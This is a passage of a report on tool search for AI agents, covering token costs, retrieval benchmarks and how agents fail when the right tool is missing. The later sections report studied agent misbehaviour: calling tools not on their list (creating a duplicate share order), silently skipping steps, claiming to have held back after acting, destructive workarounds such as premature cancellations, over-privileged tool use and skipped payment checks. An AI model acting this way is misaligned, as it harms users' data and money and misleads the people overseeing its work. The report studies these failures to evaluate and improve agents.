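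Hermes gives the model a general-purpose tool for calling whatever it finds, so the model's list of tools doesn't have to change. Arcade's system works in a similar way. The agent describes one or more tasks to a tool called SelectTools, which returns the five best definitions for each task. The agent then runs the tool it chooses through another tool, UseTool. A third tool lists the available applications, and a fourth handles authorisation. The four tools take up 993 tokens and give access to about 8,200 others.

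### What developers have measured

Anthropic reported that tool search raised accuracy in its internal tests by 25 percentage points for Claude Opus 4 and 8.6 for Opus 4.5. The gain for Opus 4.5 was smaller partly because that model was already more accurate without search. Search eliminated about half of Opus 4's errors and about two-fifths of Opus 4.5's. Both models were released in 2025, and Anthropic's current documentation for the feature describes Opus 4.5 as deprecated and doesn't include Opus 4 among the models that support it.

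The launch post also gives an example with more than 50 tools, in which the text loaded before any work begins falls from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Anthropic calls this an 85% reduction, but those token counts work out to about 89%.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* describes a test on 250 tasks from MCP Atlas, a public benchmark, with all 36 MCP servers connected. Putting the servers behind tool search cut total token use by 47% and left accuracy unchanged. The 47% covers whole tasks, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's figure, which covers only the text loaded at the start.

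Companies with competing products have reported much worse results for Anthropic's search. In Stacklok's test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the search returned the right tool 48% of the time, and the model chose correctly 34% of the time. Stacklok's own hybrid search scored 98% and 94% on these measures. Stacklok also cites what it calls independent testing by Arcade, in which Anthropic's search found the right tool 56% of the time with regex and 64% with BM25.

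But Arcade sells access to thousands of tools and now has its own search, and its test was small. *We Threw 4,000 Tools at Anthropic's New Tool Search. Here's What Happened* (Gustin, 2025) describes 25 simple tasks run against a catalogue of 4,027 tools, so regex and BM25 differed by only two tasks. These results are a reason to test the built-in search on one's own catalogue, but they don't establish how often it fails in general.

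The most detailed later measurement is from October 2026 and covers Arcade's own system. Partee and colleagues, who all work at Arcade, gave two coding agents multi-step office tasks involving email, documents and customer records. Each agent did every task both with a fixed list of 100 tools and with a search over the same 100, and repeated most tasks several times.

With Codex, search reduced input tokens by 17.2% but the bill by only 5.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the bill includes zero, although the total was lower in each of the 11 runs. Most of the text that search removed would have come from the cache at a tenth of the usual price. With Claude Code, input tokens fell by 39.6% and the bill by 21.8%. In those runs, however, the gateway with search also kept long tool results out of the conversation, while the one with the fixed list did not, so the saving can't all be attributed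 to search.

The agents completed about as many tasks either way. Codex succeeded in 276 of 327 sessions with search and 273 with the fixed list. Claude Code succeeded in 74 of 81 with search and 76 with the fixed list. Of these three developers, only Anthropic has reported a gain in accuracy, from tests it hasn't described.

The saving depended on how often the agent searched, because every search adds a turn in which the agent resends the conversation. Codex tasks with one search typically used 28.2% less input than with the fixed list, and those with three searches used 32.3% more. On short lookups with catalogues of 8 to 37 tools, search increased input by 22%. Partee and colleagues estimate that, assuming a typical session, a fixed list uses less input when the catalogue has fewer than about 25 to 28 tools.

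### Tools the model doesn't think to look for

Model-run search helps only if the model infers that a suitable tool may exist. Given the umbrella question, Claude might search for "weather", or it might answer from its training data on San Francisco's climate without searching. In the second case, the quality of the search makes no difference.

Arcade's tests give some idea of how often this happens. In 304 of the 327 Codex sessions, the agent's first search returned every tool the task required. In the other 23 sessions, the first searches missed a total of 24 required tools. Ten turned up later, when the agent searched for a part of the task that it had left out of the first search, and 13 never turned up in any search. Partee and colleagues attribute only one of the 24 misses to poor ranking and the rest to how the agent divided up the task. But the catalogue in these sessions had only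 100 tools, which made ranking fairly easy. Poor ranking would probably account for a larger share of misses in a catalogue of thousands.

*Skill Blocks* (2026) observed something similar with skills. In 16 of 84 episodes of ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science tasks, the agent loaded none of the available hints, and in 31 it loaded none of the longer reference texts. It may not always have needed them. The wording of the prompt also seemed to matter. On a question-answering benchmark, the agent was instructed to load the skill before answering, and it loaded the skill less often in preliminary runs with other instructions.

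An agent can also lose a tool that it has already found. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, found tools stay available until the software condenses older messages to save space. After that, the agent has to recognise again that it needs a tool and repeat the search.

The usual remedies are to keep a few tools always loaded and to give the model a summary of the rest. Anthropic advises developers to keep the three to five most-used tools loaded, and to add a sentence to the prompt listing the categories the model can search, such as Slack, GitHub and Jira. Its Agent SDK gives the agent a summary of the available tools. Claude Code loads the names of all its tools at the start of a session, along with any instructions from the MCP servers, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). OpenAI's namespace descriptions serve the same purpose.

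An always-loaded tool needs no search, but it takes up context in every request. The model may also use it when the catalogue contains a better one. If send_email is loaded and send_message isn't, the model might email Maria about a meeting that starts in ten minutes instead of messaging her. In Claude Code, the developer of an MCP server can mark a tool to load at the start, so the model gets its definition even if the tool would rank poorly in a search. In recent versions, users can override this and keep the tool deferred.

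A summary's usefulness depends on its wording. OpenAI warns that the model relies on a namespace's description to decide whether to load its functions. If the prompt mentions only Slack, GitHub and Jira, the model has no indication that the catalogue also has a weather tool. A complete list of names would avoid that gap, but it grows with the catalogue, and the model can't learn much from a name such as query_db_orders, which Anthropic gives as an example of a bad name. Neither company has published figures on how often its models fail to search when they should, or on how much a summary helps.

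## How often search misses the right tool, and why

A search can miss the only tool a task needs, find two of three required tools, or rank a required tool just below the cutoff for the results it returns. Researchers measure these failures with several scores, and the same search can do well on one and badly on another.

### Three scores for the same results

Suppose the user in the earlier example asks, "tell Maria the meeting moved to 3pm, and change it in my calendar too". The task now needs both send_message and update_event. The search returns two tools, send_message first and delete_event second.

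- Recall at k is the share of the needed tools that appear in the first k results. Here it is 1/2, or 0.5.
- Completeness at k is 1 if the first k results contain every needed tool and 0 otherwise. Here it is 0. Averaged over many requests, it gives the share for which the search found everything.
- nDCG at k (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also takes account of order. Each needed tool at rank i adds 1 / log₂(i + 1), and the total is divided by the highest total possible. Here the search earns 1 for send_message and nothing for delete_event. A perfect list would earn 1 + 1/log₂3, or 1.63, so the nDCG is 1/1.63, or about 0.61.

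If the search returned update_event as a third tool, recall and completeness would both rise to 1. nDCG would be only 0.92 because a wrong tool would still rank above a right one, but the order matters little to a model that reads all three definitions. In *Data-Efficient Massive Tool Retrieval*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure equivalent to completeness, called sufficiency. They argued that recall gives credit for partial lists, while an agent needs all the tools to finish its task.

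### ToolRet: 43,000 tools in one catalogue

In March 2025 Shi and colleagues released ToolRet, a benchmark for tool search, with their paper *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*. They merged 34 existing datasets into a catalogue of 43,215 tools and a set of 7,615 requests. Each request is labelled with the tools listed as the answer in its original dataset. About 37,000 of the tools are web services, and the rest are code functions and applications described in ordinary prose.

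They tested five families of search model. The table gives the best average in each family, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Family | nDCG@10, request alone | Completeness@10, request alone | nDCG@10, with instruction | Completeness@10, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching (BM25) | 22.3 | 22.2 | 36.5 | 39.0 |
| Dual encoders trained for a single search task | 22.3 | 22.1 | 34.4 | 35.7 |
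| Embedding models trained on many tasks | 33.8 | 32.1 | 46.0 | 45.4 |
| Cross-encoders reranking a shortlist | 35.5 | 34.1 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| General language models reranking a shortlist | 30.8 | 31.0 | 38.8 | 38.6 |

NV-Embed-v1, the best embedding model, scored 33.83 for nDCG, the paper's headline figure. nDCG gives partial credit, so this doesn't mean the model succeeded on 34% of requests. Completeness, the share of requests for which a model found every labelled tool, is closer to a success rate. NV-Embed-v1's completeness was 32.1%, but that average gives the three types of tool equal weight. For web services, which account for about two-thirds of the requests, its completeness was only 23%. Weighted by the number of requests, its overall completeness was about 28%.

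The instructions briefly state what kind of tool to look for. GPT-4o wrote them after seeing the right tools, so they contain a hint that no real search would have, and the scores with instructions are probably too high. The request-only scores may be too low for model-run search, because an agent that writes its own query can often describe the tool it needs better than the user's request does.

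Shi and colleagues offer two explanations for the low scores. The first is that requests and tool descriptions share few words. Overlap, measured by ROUGE-L, was 0.06 on ToolRet and between 0.11 and 0.34 on conventional search benchmarks. The second is that most search models learned from questions and passages of text, and matching a need to a tool is a different task. The second explanation probably matters more for some of the models. BM25 matches words, so low overlap should hurt it most, yet it beat ColBERT and Contriever, two neural models trained on web search.

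Poor search also made agents less successful. On one part of ToolBench, GPT-3.5 completed 62% of tasks with the hand-picked tools and 50.6% with tools from an ordinary embedding model. Shi and colleagues then built a training set of more than 200,000 requests, each paired with its right tools and ten wrong ones that a search had ranked highly. Training on it improved every search model they tried, and they report that it raised agents' pass rates by 10 to 20%. These results suggest that search quality matters, but GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, so they are weaker evidence of how much it matters today.

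### More recent scores

*Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 7,360 of the ToolRet requests, using a version of the catalogue with fuller tool descriptions. Averaged over the three types of tool, Qwen3-Embedding-8B had an nDCG@10 of 45.8 and a completeness of 46.7%. Tool-Embed-4B, a model trained specifically for tool search, scored 52.0 and 51.2%. Better models don't explain all of the improvement over earlier results, because NV-Embed-v1's nDCG@10 also rose, from 33.8 on the original request-only test to 40.3 on this one.

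The highest figures come from *MagicSelector* (2026), by a team at the phone maker HONOR. Its system splits a request into smaller tasks, searches for tools, reranks them and cuts the list where the scores drop sharply. The team's own results on ToolRet show an nDCG@10 of 59.9 for the full system and an nDCG of 54.2 for its embedding model alone. The full system's completeness was 59.2%, which means the search left out at least one labelled tool for about four requests in ten.

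Searches of a single company's catalogue, such as Li and colleagues' hybrid search of Alibaba Cloud's tools, have done much better than searches of ToolRet. ToolRet is harder partly because it combines tools from many unrelated sources, often with several versions of the same service.

Search also misses the right tool less often when it returns a longer list. Tian and Guan (2026), in *Toollery*, tested searches on 457 functions from a public benchmark in which each request needs only one function. With BM25 and an index that included sample requests, the right function came first for 70.0% of requests, in the first five for 91.1%, in the first ten for 94.2% and in the first 50 for 97.9%. A search limited to five results, Anthropic's default, would therefore miss the right function for about one request in eleven on this fairly easy catalogue.

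### Requests that need several tools

If a search finds each needed tool 90% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all the tools for a three-tool task about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and for a five-tool task about 59% of the time. To find all three tools 90% of the time, it would have to find each one about 96.5% of the time.

Independence is only an assumption, though. If search finds each of three tools 90% of the time, the chance of finding all three could be anywhere from 70%, if it never misses two at once, to 90%, if it always misses all three together. A vague request can make every tool hard to find, so the misses tend to coincide, which raises that chance for a given recall. Competition for places on the list lowers it, because a place that goes to one tool is unavailable to another.

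Tian and Guan, who work at Huawei, tested search on 3,396 real requests to a car's voice assistant with 220 tools. Half the requests needed two tools and half needed three. On average, BM25's top 10 results included 54.5% of the tools a request needed (recall at 10), and they included every needed tool for 22.4% of requests (completeness). If finding one needed tool didn't affect the chance of finding another, completeness would be about 23%. The two figures could still be close because opposite effects cancel out.

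The other results are from ToolBench. Hong, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Tools Are Not Islands*, report that ToolBench's own trained search model had a recall at 5 of 68.9% and a completeness of 61.1%. About a fifth of ToolBench's tool sets contain only one tool, so if every tool had the same independent chance of being found, completeness would be at most about 52%. The higher actual figure suggests that the search tended to find all the tools for some requests and few or none for others.

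Some needed tools are also hard to infer from the request. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a film cover from the Harry Potter collection. The user mentions only the result, but the agent has to search for the collection, fetch its list of films and then fetch the images for one of them. In the part of their benchmark that includes film tools, the catalogue had just 54 entries, but the baseline search found all the needed tools in its first five results for only 15 of the 90 test requests (16.7%). A language model trained to rewrite the requests raised this to 29 (32.2%).

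Searching separately for each part of a task should help. To measure how much it could help if the split were nearly ideal, Zhu and colleagues gave a language model the right tools' documentation and had it divide each request into one sub-request per needed tool. NV-Embed-v1's completeness rose from 60.0% to 88.3% on code functions, but only from 24.0% to 29.0% on web services. Most of the difficulty with web services would therefore remain even if an agent planned its searches perfectly.

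### Retrieving tools as a set

Most searches score each tool separately, so they ignore what is already on the list. Hong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a trip from Chicago to Tokyo. The user wants return flights, a hotel, a weather forecast and a budget converted into yen. A trained search model gives these scores:

| Tool | Score |
|---|---|
| Flight | 0.92 |
| CheapFlight | 0.89 |
| FlightTracker | 0.87 |
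| Hotel | 0.80 |
| Weather | 0.55 |
| Currency | 0.32 |

Suppose a search returns three flight tools and one hotel tool. If the list includes only half of the tools the task needs, its recall is 0.5, and its completeness is 0 because some needed tools are missing. Once the list has one good flight tool, the second and third add almost nothing, but the search cannot take this into account.

Their method, HYSET, scores whole sets of tools. The score has two parts:

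F(x, E) = F_set(E) + F_align(x, E)

Here x is the request and E is a candidate set. F_align measures how well the set fits the request. F_set measures how well the set's tools go together by adding up a learned score for every pair. Those pair scores depend on the size of the set. For example, a weather tool and a currency tool appear together in 0.4% of ToolBench's two-tool sets but in 23% of its four-tool sets, where they are often part of the same travel task.

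Scoring every possible set from 13,860 tools would take far too long, so HYSET first makes a shortlist of 20. It picks 15 tools that individually fit the request and five that go well with those 15, which is how Currency could get onto the list despite its low score. HYSET then scores all 21,699 sets of one to five tools from the shortlist. The whole search takes about 12 milliseconds, roughly twice as long as a single embedding search.

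On 600 ToolBench requests, the smaller version of HYSET scored 77.6% on completeness at 5, against 70.0% for ToolGen, the best existing method in that test. Its lead in recall was smaller, at 84.8% to 81.4%. Completeness fell to 67.4% when Hong and colleagues removed the part that scores how tools go together, and to 73.7% when they used the same pair scores for sets of every size. This is fairly good evidence that scoring tools as sets helps find complete sets.

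The effect on task completion is less certain. Agents completed 69.7% of tasks with HYSET and 62.3% with ToolGen, as judged by GPT-4. But HYSET was also trained on feedback about which tool sets led to successful runs. With the same feedback, ToolGen reached 66.9%, which narrows the gap to about three points.

HYSET also depends on records of which tools people or agents have used together. Its completeness fell to 70.7% on tools it had not seen in training and to 65.3% on unseen tool categories. Many MCP catalogues keep growing, a case that Hong and colleagues leave to future work.

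### Where the misses arise

In *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank*, Sorathiya, Zhang and Akhbari (2026) separated retrieval failures from ranking failures. Their system, which Amazon uses internally, retrieves 15 candidates and has a language model rank them. They tested it on 7,278 tools from ToolRet and counted how often a correct tool came first. This catalogue is much smaller than the full benchmark's, so the results cannot be compared with the scores above.

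As Sorathiya and colleagues enlarged the catalogue from 10 tools to 7,278, the search system's accuracy fell from 81% to 39%. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model that saw the catalogue directly in its prompt, fell from 85% to 12%. The two methods were about equal at 500 tools. Nova Micro's drop was partly due to limited space, because the software cut 4,023 tools from the prompt at the largest catalogue size. The comparison used only 100 requests, and a model with a larger context window would probably have kept its advantage over search for longer.

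At full size, a right tool reached the list of 15 for about 56% of requests, and the language model then ranked it first about 70% of the time, which gives the 39% (0.56 × 0.70 = 0.39). Retrieval therefore accounts for 44 of the 61 failures in every hundred requests, or about 70%.

Better retrieval improved final accuracy only slightly in tests by Sorathiya and colleagues, although they conclude that further gains must come from it. On the full set of requests, replacing BM25 with Amazon's Titan embeddings raised the share with a right tool in the first 15 results from 54.9% to 62.5%, but final accuracy rose only from 38.8% to 39.7%. They explain this by saying that the ranking step was equally accurate with either search. However, their figures imply that when a right tool was on the list, the model ranked it first about 71% of the time with BM25 and 64% with Titan. The ranking model seems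 to have failed to recognise the extra tools that Titan found.

### Whether better descriptions help

In the "enrich" step, a language model rewrites each tool's entry before anyone searches, adding a summary, keywords, and examples of when to use the tool and when not to. Sorathiya and colleagues report no measurable gain on well-documented catalogues. Accuracy rose from 12.4% to 12.5% on ToolRet and did not change on a catalogue of app functions. It fell by 4.4 points on a collection of skills, where the original wording already matched the requests closely.

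The ToolRet result is weaker than it looks. The test ran all 7,961 requests against a sample of 1,000 tools, so the right tool was missing from the catalogue for most requests. The unenriched entries also contained some added keywords. In a second test, Sorathiya and colleagues kept only the 1,252 requests whose right tool was in the sample and started from the original descriptions. Enrichment then raised accuracy from 72.0% to 77.8%. Spread over all 7,961 requests, that gain would be less than one percentage point, which the first test could easily have missed.

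Enrichment helped much more when the entries were poor. With only tool names, it raised accuracy from 8.5% to 34.1%. The language model couldn't do much with an obscure name. With a name and one sentence, enrichment brought accuracy to 77.6%, almost the same as with a full description.

Tian and Guan's Toollery adds sample requests to each tool's entry, as ScaleMCP does, but only three per tool. On the car requests, this raised completeness at 10 from 22.4% to 38.1%. The agent chose exactly the right set of tools 26.8% of the time, up from 16.3%. There was almost nothing to gain on two public sets of functions, because search by embeddings already found 97% to 100% of the right tools. The Amazon and Huawei results fit the view that adding to the entries helps when descriptions are sparse or users phrase things differently from developers.

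Tian and Guan tried a simpler remedy, reserving some of the ten places for the most popular tools. Completeness dropped to 30.2% with three reserved places and 23.0% with five, because the popular tools pushed out ones that suited the request. Keeping popular tools loaded in addition to the search results would avoid this problem.

### Whether benchmarks overstate the failures

All these scores depend on which tools are labelled as correct. ToolRet took its labels from the datasets it merged, and none of those datasets could list suitable tools from the others. For example, at least five tools in the catalogue can look up historical events on a certain date, but ToolRet labels only one as correct for that request, so a search that returns only the others gets no credit.

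Shi and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that similar tools often differ in ways that matter, so a good search should find the most suitable one. If a user wants news in Chinese, for instance, a search tool with a language setting is better than one without. This defence is reasonable for such cases, but it assumes that the labelled tool is the best in the merged catalogue. The people who wrote the labels for each single dataset didn't check this.

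Zhu and colleagues tested the objection. They split each request into parts, retrieved 20 candidate tools for each part, and had GPT-4o-mini decide which ones could replace the labelled tool. Claude Sonnet 5 then checked whether the resulting combinations would work together, because one company's service can't use a message ID from another's. They found at least one unlabelled equivalent for 67.9% of the parts, and an average of 5.3 acceptable combinations per request.

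Accepting these alternatives raised nDCG@10 by an average of 5 to 7 points across eight general search models. Qwen3-Embedding-8B's completeness rose from 46.7% to 52.0%, and Tool-Embed-4B's from 51.2% to 54.2%. So the benchmark overstated failure, but both models still failed to return a complete set for nearly half the requests.

The new labels also reduced the apparent benefit of specialised training. Tool-Embed-4B's lead over its counterpart without that training shrank from 7.2 points of nDCG to 3.8. Evidently, the model had partly learned which of several equivalent tools the original labels favoured. The same may be true of Shi and colleagues' training gains, because the three collections they trained on also supply many of ToolRet's test requests.

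Zhu and colleagues' count could be too high or too low. The language models judged tools from their documentation without running them, so they may have accepted some that don't work. The candidates came only from the top 20 results of one embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, so equivalents it ranked lower stayed unlabelled. Choosing candidates this way may also have favoured that model and related models, which gained the most on applications described in prose.

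ToolRet has plainer errors too. Sorathiya and colleagues found that one of its sources, with 500 requests, has corrupted labels that refer to 287 tools missing from the catalogue. Every method scored near zero on that source, and leaving it out raised each method's score by about two points. Errors in other benchmarks can make systems look better than they are. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tests for tool-calling agents, found that experts disagreed with 92 of 496 official verdicts. In one case, a user asked to return two orders, the agent only transferred the user to a human, and the benchmark counted this as a success.

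### Near misses that would and would not have worked

Tian and Guan describe many of the individual failures they examined as near misses. Their six printed examples vary a good deal in whether the returned tools would have worked, though we can judge this only from the tools' names and short descriptions.

| Request | Labelled tool that the search missed | What it returned | Would that have served? |
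|---|---|---|---|
| Find a recent news article about the coronavirus | A general web search | Several news searches and a search engine | Very probably |
| Find flight prices from New York to New Delhi | A general web search | One-way and return flight searches | Yes, if they cover the route and give prices |
| Count coins and enemies in a Super Mario recording | An image-editing skill | Skills for extracting video frames and counting objects | Probably, unless the frames need editing first |
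| Plan a seven-day trip for two from Minneapolis | Searches for flights, restaurants, attractions and distances | General travel planners and a search for accommodation | Only if a planner can look up the rest itself |
| Explain how to use list_files | A particular help tool | list_files itself and a general help tool | list_files would not; the general help tool might |
| Fix build errors in a Java project | Three guides to Maven, a Java build tool | General debugging guides and one for a Python package manager | Mostly not |

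The news and flight searches look like labelling failures. A dedicated flight search is arguably a better answer than the general web search that the benchmark marked as correct. The Java example looks more like a search failure, although Tian and Guan call its results plausible too. A guide to Python packages won't help fix a Maven configuration, and general debugging advice is a poor substitute for three specific guides.

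The travel example depends on what the planner can do. If the planner is only a set of written instructions, the agent would still need tools to find real flights and restaurants. Completeness treats this case the same way as the news example, as would a looser rule that accepted anything on the right subject.

Six hand-picked examples can't show how common each kind of miss is. To find out, someone would have to run the returned tools on a random sample of failures and check the results. Similarity scores can't replace that test, because update_event and delete_event scored almost the same despite doing different things.

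## What an agent does when the right tool is not returned

A search that misses the right tool usually still returns something. Ranking by similarity always produces a top five, and nothing on the list tells the model that a better tool exists elsewhere in the catalogue. Suppose a user asks an agent to move a calendar meeting with Maria to 3pm, and the search fails to return update_event. The agent might:

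- search again, perhaps for "reschedule";
- use a similar tool, for instance by deleting the event and creating a new one;
- answer without a tool, by explaining how to change the event by hand;
- stop and say that it can't edit the calendar;
- report that it has moved the meeting when it hasn't.

No study seems to have counted all five outcomes after real retrieval misses. The closest evidence comes from tests in which researchers remove a needed tool.

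### Tests with a needed tool missing

*Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on BFCL, a public benchmark for tool calling. In 200 of its conversations, the benchmark withholds a needed tool for one turn and supplies it on the next. Until then, the model should say that it can't do what the user wants. The table shows how often some of the models did so, and how often the benchmark passed them anyway.

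| Model | Said it couldn't do the task | Passed by the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.5% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5 | 40.0% | 47.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 37.0% | 69.5% |
| xLAM-2-70b | 17.0% | 76.5% |
| Hammer-2.1-7B | 0% | 27.5% |

xLAM-2-70b, which its developers trained specifically to call tools, had the highest pass rate of the 26 and rarely admitted that anything was missing. The benchmark skips the turn with the missing tool when it checks the results, so a model can do the wrong thing there and still pass.

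Two copies of Claude Opus 4.7 then examined 78 conversations in which a smaller xLAM model had not reported that a tool was missing. In 92.3% of them, it had called the missing tool. In one, the user wanted to buy Tesla shares, and the model called place_order with the correct details although that tool was not on its list. When the tool was restored on the next turn, the model called it again and created a duplicate order. The first call had evidently gone through, so removing the tool from the list had not disabled it. Another model, Qwen3-8B, which had no tool for filling a car's tank, skipped that step without mentioning it and started the engine.

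Zhao and colleagues identified refusals by searching for typical phrases, so their figures miss some acceptable responses. *UniACE* (2026), which scores the same type of conversation, also gives credit for a valid workaround, or for doing part of the task and explaining the rest. An agent fails if it invents a call, uses an unrelated tool, doesn't mention the problem or resorts to a destructive workaround.

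Agents did better in *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used a different design. It paired each of 263 tasks with a near-copy in which the agent should hold back, and gave credit only if the agent handled both versions correctly. In the easiest of its eight scenarios, the near-copy lacks tools that the task requires. The 17 models handled 67% of these pairs correctly on average, ranging from 38.0% for GPT-4o to 96.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

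When GPT-5 could do the normal version of a task, it correctly held back on 85.7% of the near-copies, more than double its refusal rate on BFCL. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because Liu and colleagues had a language model judge the replies and also counted a request for clarification as correct. Each scenario had only 30 to 39 pairs and each model attempted them once, so individual scores are rough.

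The eight scenarios cover ambiguous requests and conflicting evidence as well as missing tools. Across all the runs where agents should have held back, they did so and said so in 59.9%. In 17.8% they did not take the action but didn't say so, and in 19.7% they took it. In the remaining 2.6% they took the action and then claimed to have held back. No breakdown is available for missing tools alone.

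There is less evidence on the other outcomes. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) distinguishes tools that a person could easily replace, such as a calculator for 1 + 1, from those that a person could not, such as a rocket simulator. An agent may be right to answer without the first kind. There seems to be no figure for how often agents answer from memory after a failed search, or how often those answers are correct.

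There is also no general figure for searching again, because the BFCL and AgentAbstain tests gave the models no catalogue to search. In Arcade's Codex sessions, later searches found ten of the 24 tools that the first searches had missed. In *AgentGym2*, Xi, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a basic set of tools, such as a browser and a code runner, and included 57 tasks that required the models to find other tools online. They list insufficient exploration as a recurring failure.

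### SING's analysis of failed runs

A run can also fail before the search, if the agent never asks for what it needs. *SING* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, June 2026) separates this from retrieval failure. Its system searches 7,471 tools on 779 MCP servers. A language model writes sample requests for each tool and reduces them to short goals, such as "geocode address to coordinates". A graph links these goals to tools and servers, and also links tools that often follow one another in a task. The search combines similarity of meaning with closeness in this graph, and the agent can search again as the task develops.

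They compared SING with MCP-Zero, the earlier method that picks a server first, on 500 tasks from MCP-Atlas. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran the tasks. In the restricted setting, agents searched only the benchmark's own servers, and in the global setting they searched all 779. A language model then read each failed run and assigned it the earliest cause that prevented success:

- Query formulation: the agent's searches never covered something the task needed.
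- Retrieval: the agent asked for the right thing, but no tool with that capability came back.
- Tool use: a suitable tool was available, and the agent used it wrongly or picked another.
- Reasoning or other: the agent used the right tools correctly and failed for some other reason, such as leaving a fact out of its answer.

| Setting | Method | Failed tasks | Due to retrieval | Due to other causes |
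|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | MCP-Zero | 273 | 84 | 189 |
| Restricted | SING | 252 | 64 | 188 |
| Global | MCP-Zero | 329 | 156 | 173 |
| Global | SING | 299 | 91 | 208 |

The last column is the difference between the two before it. In the global setting, SING reduced retrieval failures by 65 but total failures by only 30, because more runs got past the search and then failed at a later step. Agents given the right servers without searching still passed only 65.2% of the tasks and failed about 174. A single model judged the cause of each failure, so small differences between the counts for each cause mean little.

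Two of the failed runs show why searching again doesn't always help. In one, the agent had to find the moon phase on the day and month when the author of *The Haunting of Hill House* died, but in the year the book came out. It searched several times for moon-phase tools and never for one that could look up the author's date of death. In the other, the agent needed data from a Cassandra database. It reworded its search more than 15 times but kept getting tools for a different database, MongoDB.

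Substitute tools can work well, though. One task asked for the straight-line distance between two national parks in Alaska, and the search returned neither of the two servers in the benchmark's solution. The agent tried Google Maps, found that server unavailable, got the coordinates from OpenStreetMap and calculated the distance itself. The judge accepted its answer of 1,279 km, which was close to the expected 1,283.5 km.

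This case was probably not rare. In the global setting, SING's first five results included every server in the benchmark's solution for only 5.4% of tasks, yet agents passed 40.2%. Some of the difference must come from later searches, and the rest from equivalent tools or the model's own knowledge. Blocking all substitutes would therefore prevent many successful runs.

### Failures that look like success

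A tool call can also succeed technically and still mislead the agent. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited 15 biology and medicine databases in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. They looked for silent failures, in which a call appears to work but the information is incomplete or distorted and the agent or user gets no adequate warning. A language model proposed likely faults from the documentation and tested them with an agent. Two of the researchers then reviewed 198 test cases by hand and confirmed 91 failures.

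The audit selected cases already suspected of having a fault, so the 46% doesn't estimate how often tools fail. Most of the failures arose in the databases' programming interfaces (52) or in the wrappers that connect those interfaces to the agent (25). The test requests named the tool or database to use, so these cases don't measure how well agents find tools.

| Example | What happened | Where the fault lay |
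|---|---|---|
| EMDB, a database of molecular structures | A search returned at most 1,000 records from a collection of more than 61,000 | The wrapper |
| ClinicalTrials.gov | The call succeeded with empty outcomes and no notice that the trial had posted no results | The programming interface |
| ClinicalTrials.gov | The agent searched for "FDAAA 801 violations" when the correct term was "FDAAA 801", and found nothing | The agent's use of the tool |
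| KEGG, a database of biological pathways | No function could check whether a pathway module was complete, so the agent worked it out from the definition and got the rule wrong | A missing function, then the agent's reasoning |

The KEGG case is the closest to a retrieval miss, because the agent lacked a function and improvised. But the interface didn't include that function, so no search could have found it.

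Singh and colleagues also observed that the agent generally reported obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention silent ones. A retrieval miss is also silent when the search returns five plausible tools, because the agent gets no error, unlike when it calls a tool that no longer exists.

### When a miss becomes a safety problem

If an agent can't find a weather tool and says so, the user loses a little time. Failing to find a tool becomes a safety problem when the agent responds in a way that could cause harm nobody agreed to risk, for example by making a change that is hard to undo, using more access than the task requires or skipping a check. A false report of success makes each of these worse, because nobody knows the result needs correcting.

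Models don't seem to become more careful when they can change something. Liu and colleagues found that, when agents should have held back, they did so 58.5% of the time on tasks that changed data and 61.8% of the time on tasks that only produced information. The three cases below are hypothetical, each with the closest evidence.

When the search doesn't return a tool for editing something, an agent may delete it and create a replacement. Suppose a user asks an agent to move Maria's meeting to 3pm, and the search returns delete_event and create_event but not update_event. The agent can delete the meeting and create another at 3pm, and the calendar will show the right time. But the new event may lack the original's notes, guest list and video link, and the guests may receive a cancellation. If the agent deletes the original and then fails to create the new event, the user will have no meeting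 on the calendar.

No study appears to have measured this substitution when a search fails to return the right tool, but agents do take destructive steps too early. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Creating the new calendar event before deleting the old one would reduce the danger, though it wouldn't preserve the guests' replies.

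When a search doesn't return the narrow tool an agent needs, the agent may use a broader one. Suppose a user wants one customer's phone number. The catalogue has get_customer_phone, but the search returns only run_database_query, which can read and change every record. The agent can still answer correctly, but a mistake in the query, or a malicious instruction in something the agent reads, could now affect the whole database.

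*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studies a related problem, which it calls over-privileged tool selection. An agent's choice counts as over-privileged if a tool with less access could also do the task and the agent hasn't yet ruled it out. This includes switching to a more powerful tool after a temporary fault in a weaker one. But the definition covers only the tools available to the agent, so if the search never returned get_customer_phone, the choice would not count as over-privileged.

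*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested showing the model how much access each tool has. This reduced premature use of powerful tools in every model that had shown the problem at a measurable rate. Adding irrelevant information in the same format did not have this effect. Access labels can't make an agent choose a tool it hasn't seen. They might prompt it to search for a narrower one, but this still needs to be tested.

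An agent can skip a safety check because it never searches for the tool that performs it. Suppose a company expects agents to run verify_bank_details before any payment to a new account, and a user writes "pay the contractor's invoice". The user doesn't mention verification, so the agent searches only for a payment tool, finds send_payment and uses it. The call succeeds, and the agent truthfully reports that it has paid the invoice. If a fraudster had changed the account number, nothing in the run would have revealed it.

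Ordinary scores make this case hard to detect. If the benchmark's labels list only send_payment as necessary, the search gets a perfect completeness score even though it missed the checking tool. A search that scores tools as a set, such as HYSET, might return both, but only if earlier users had regularly run them together.

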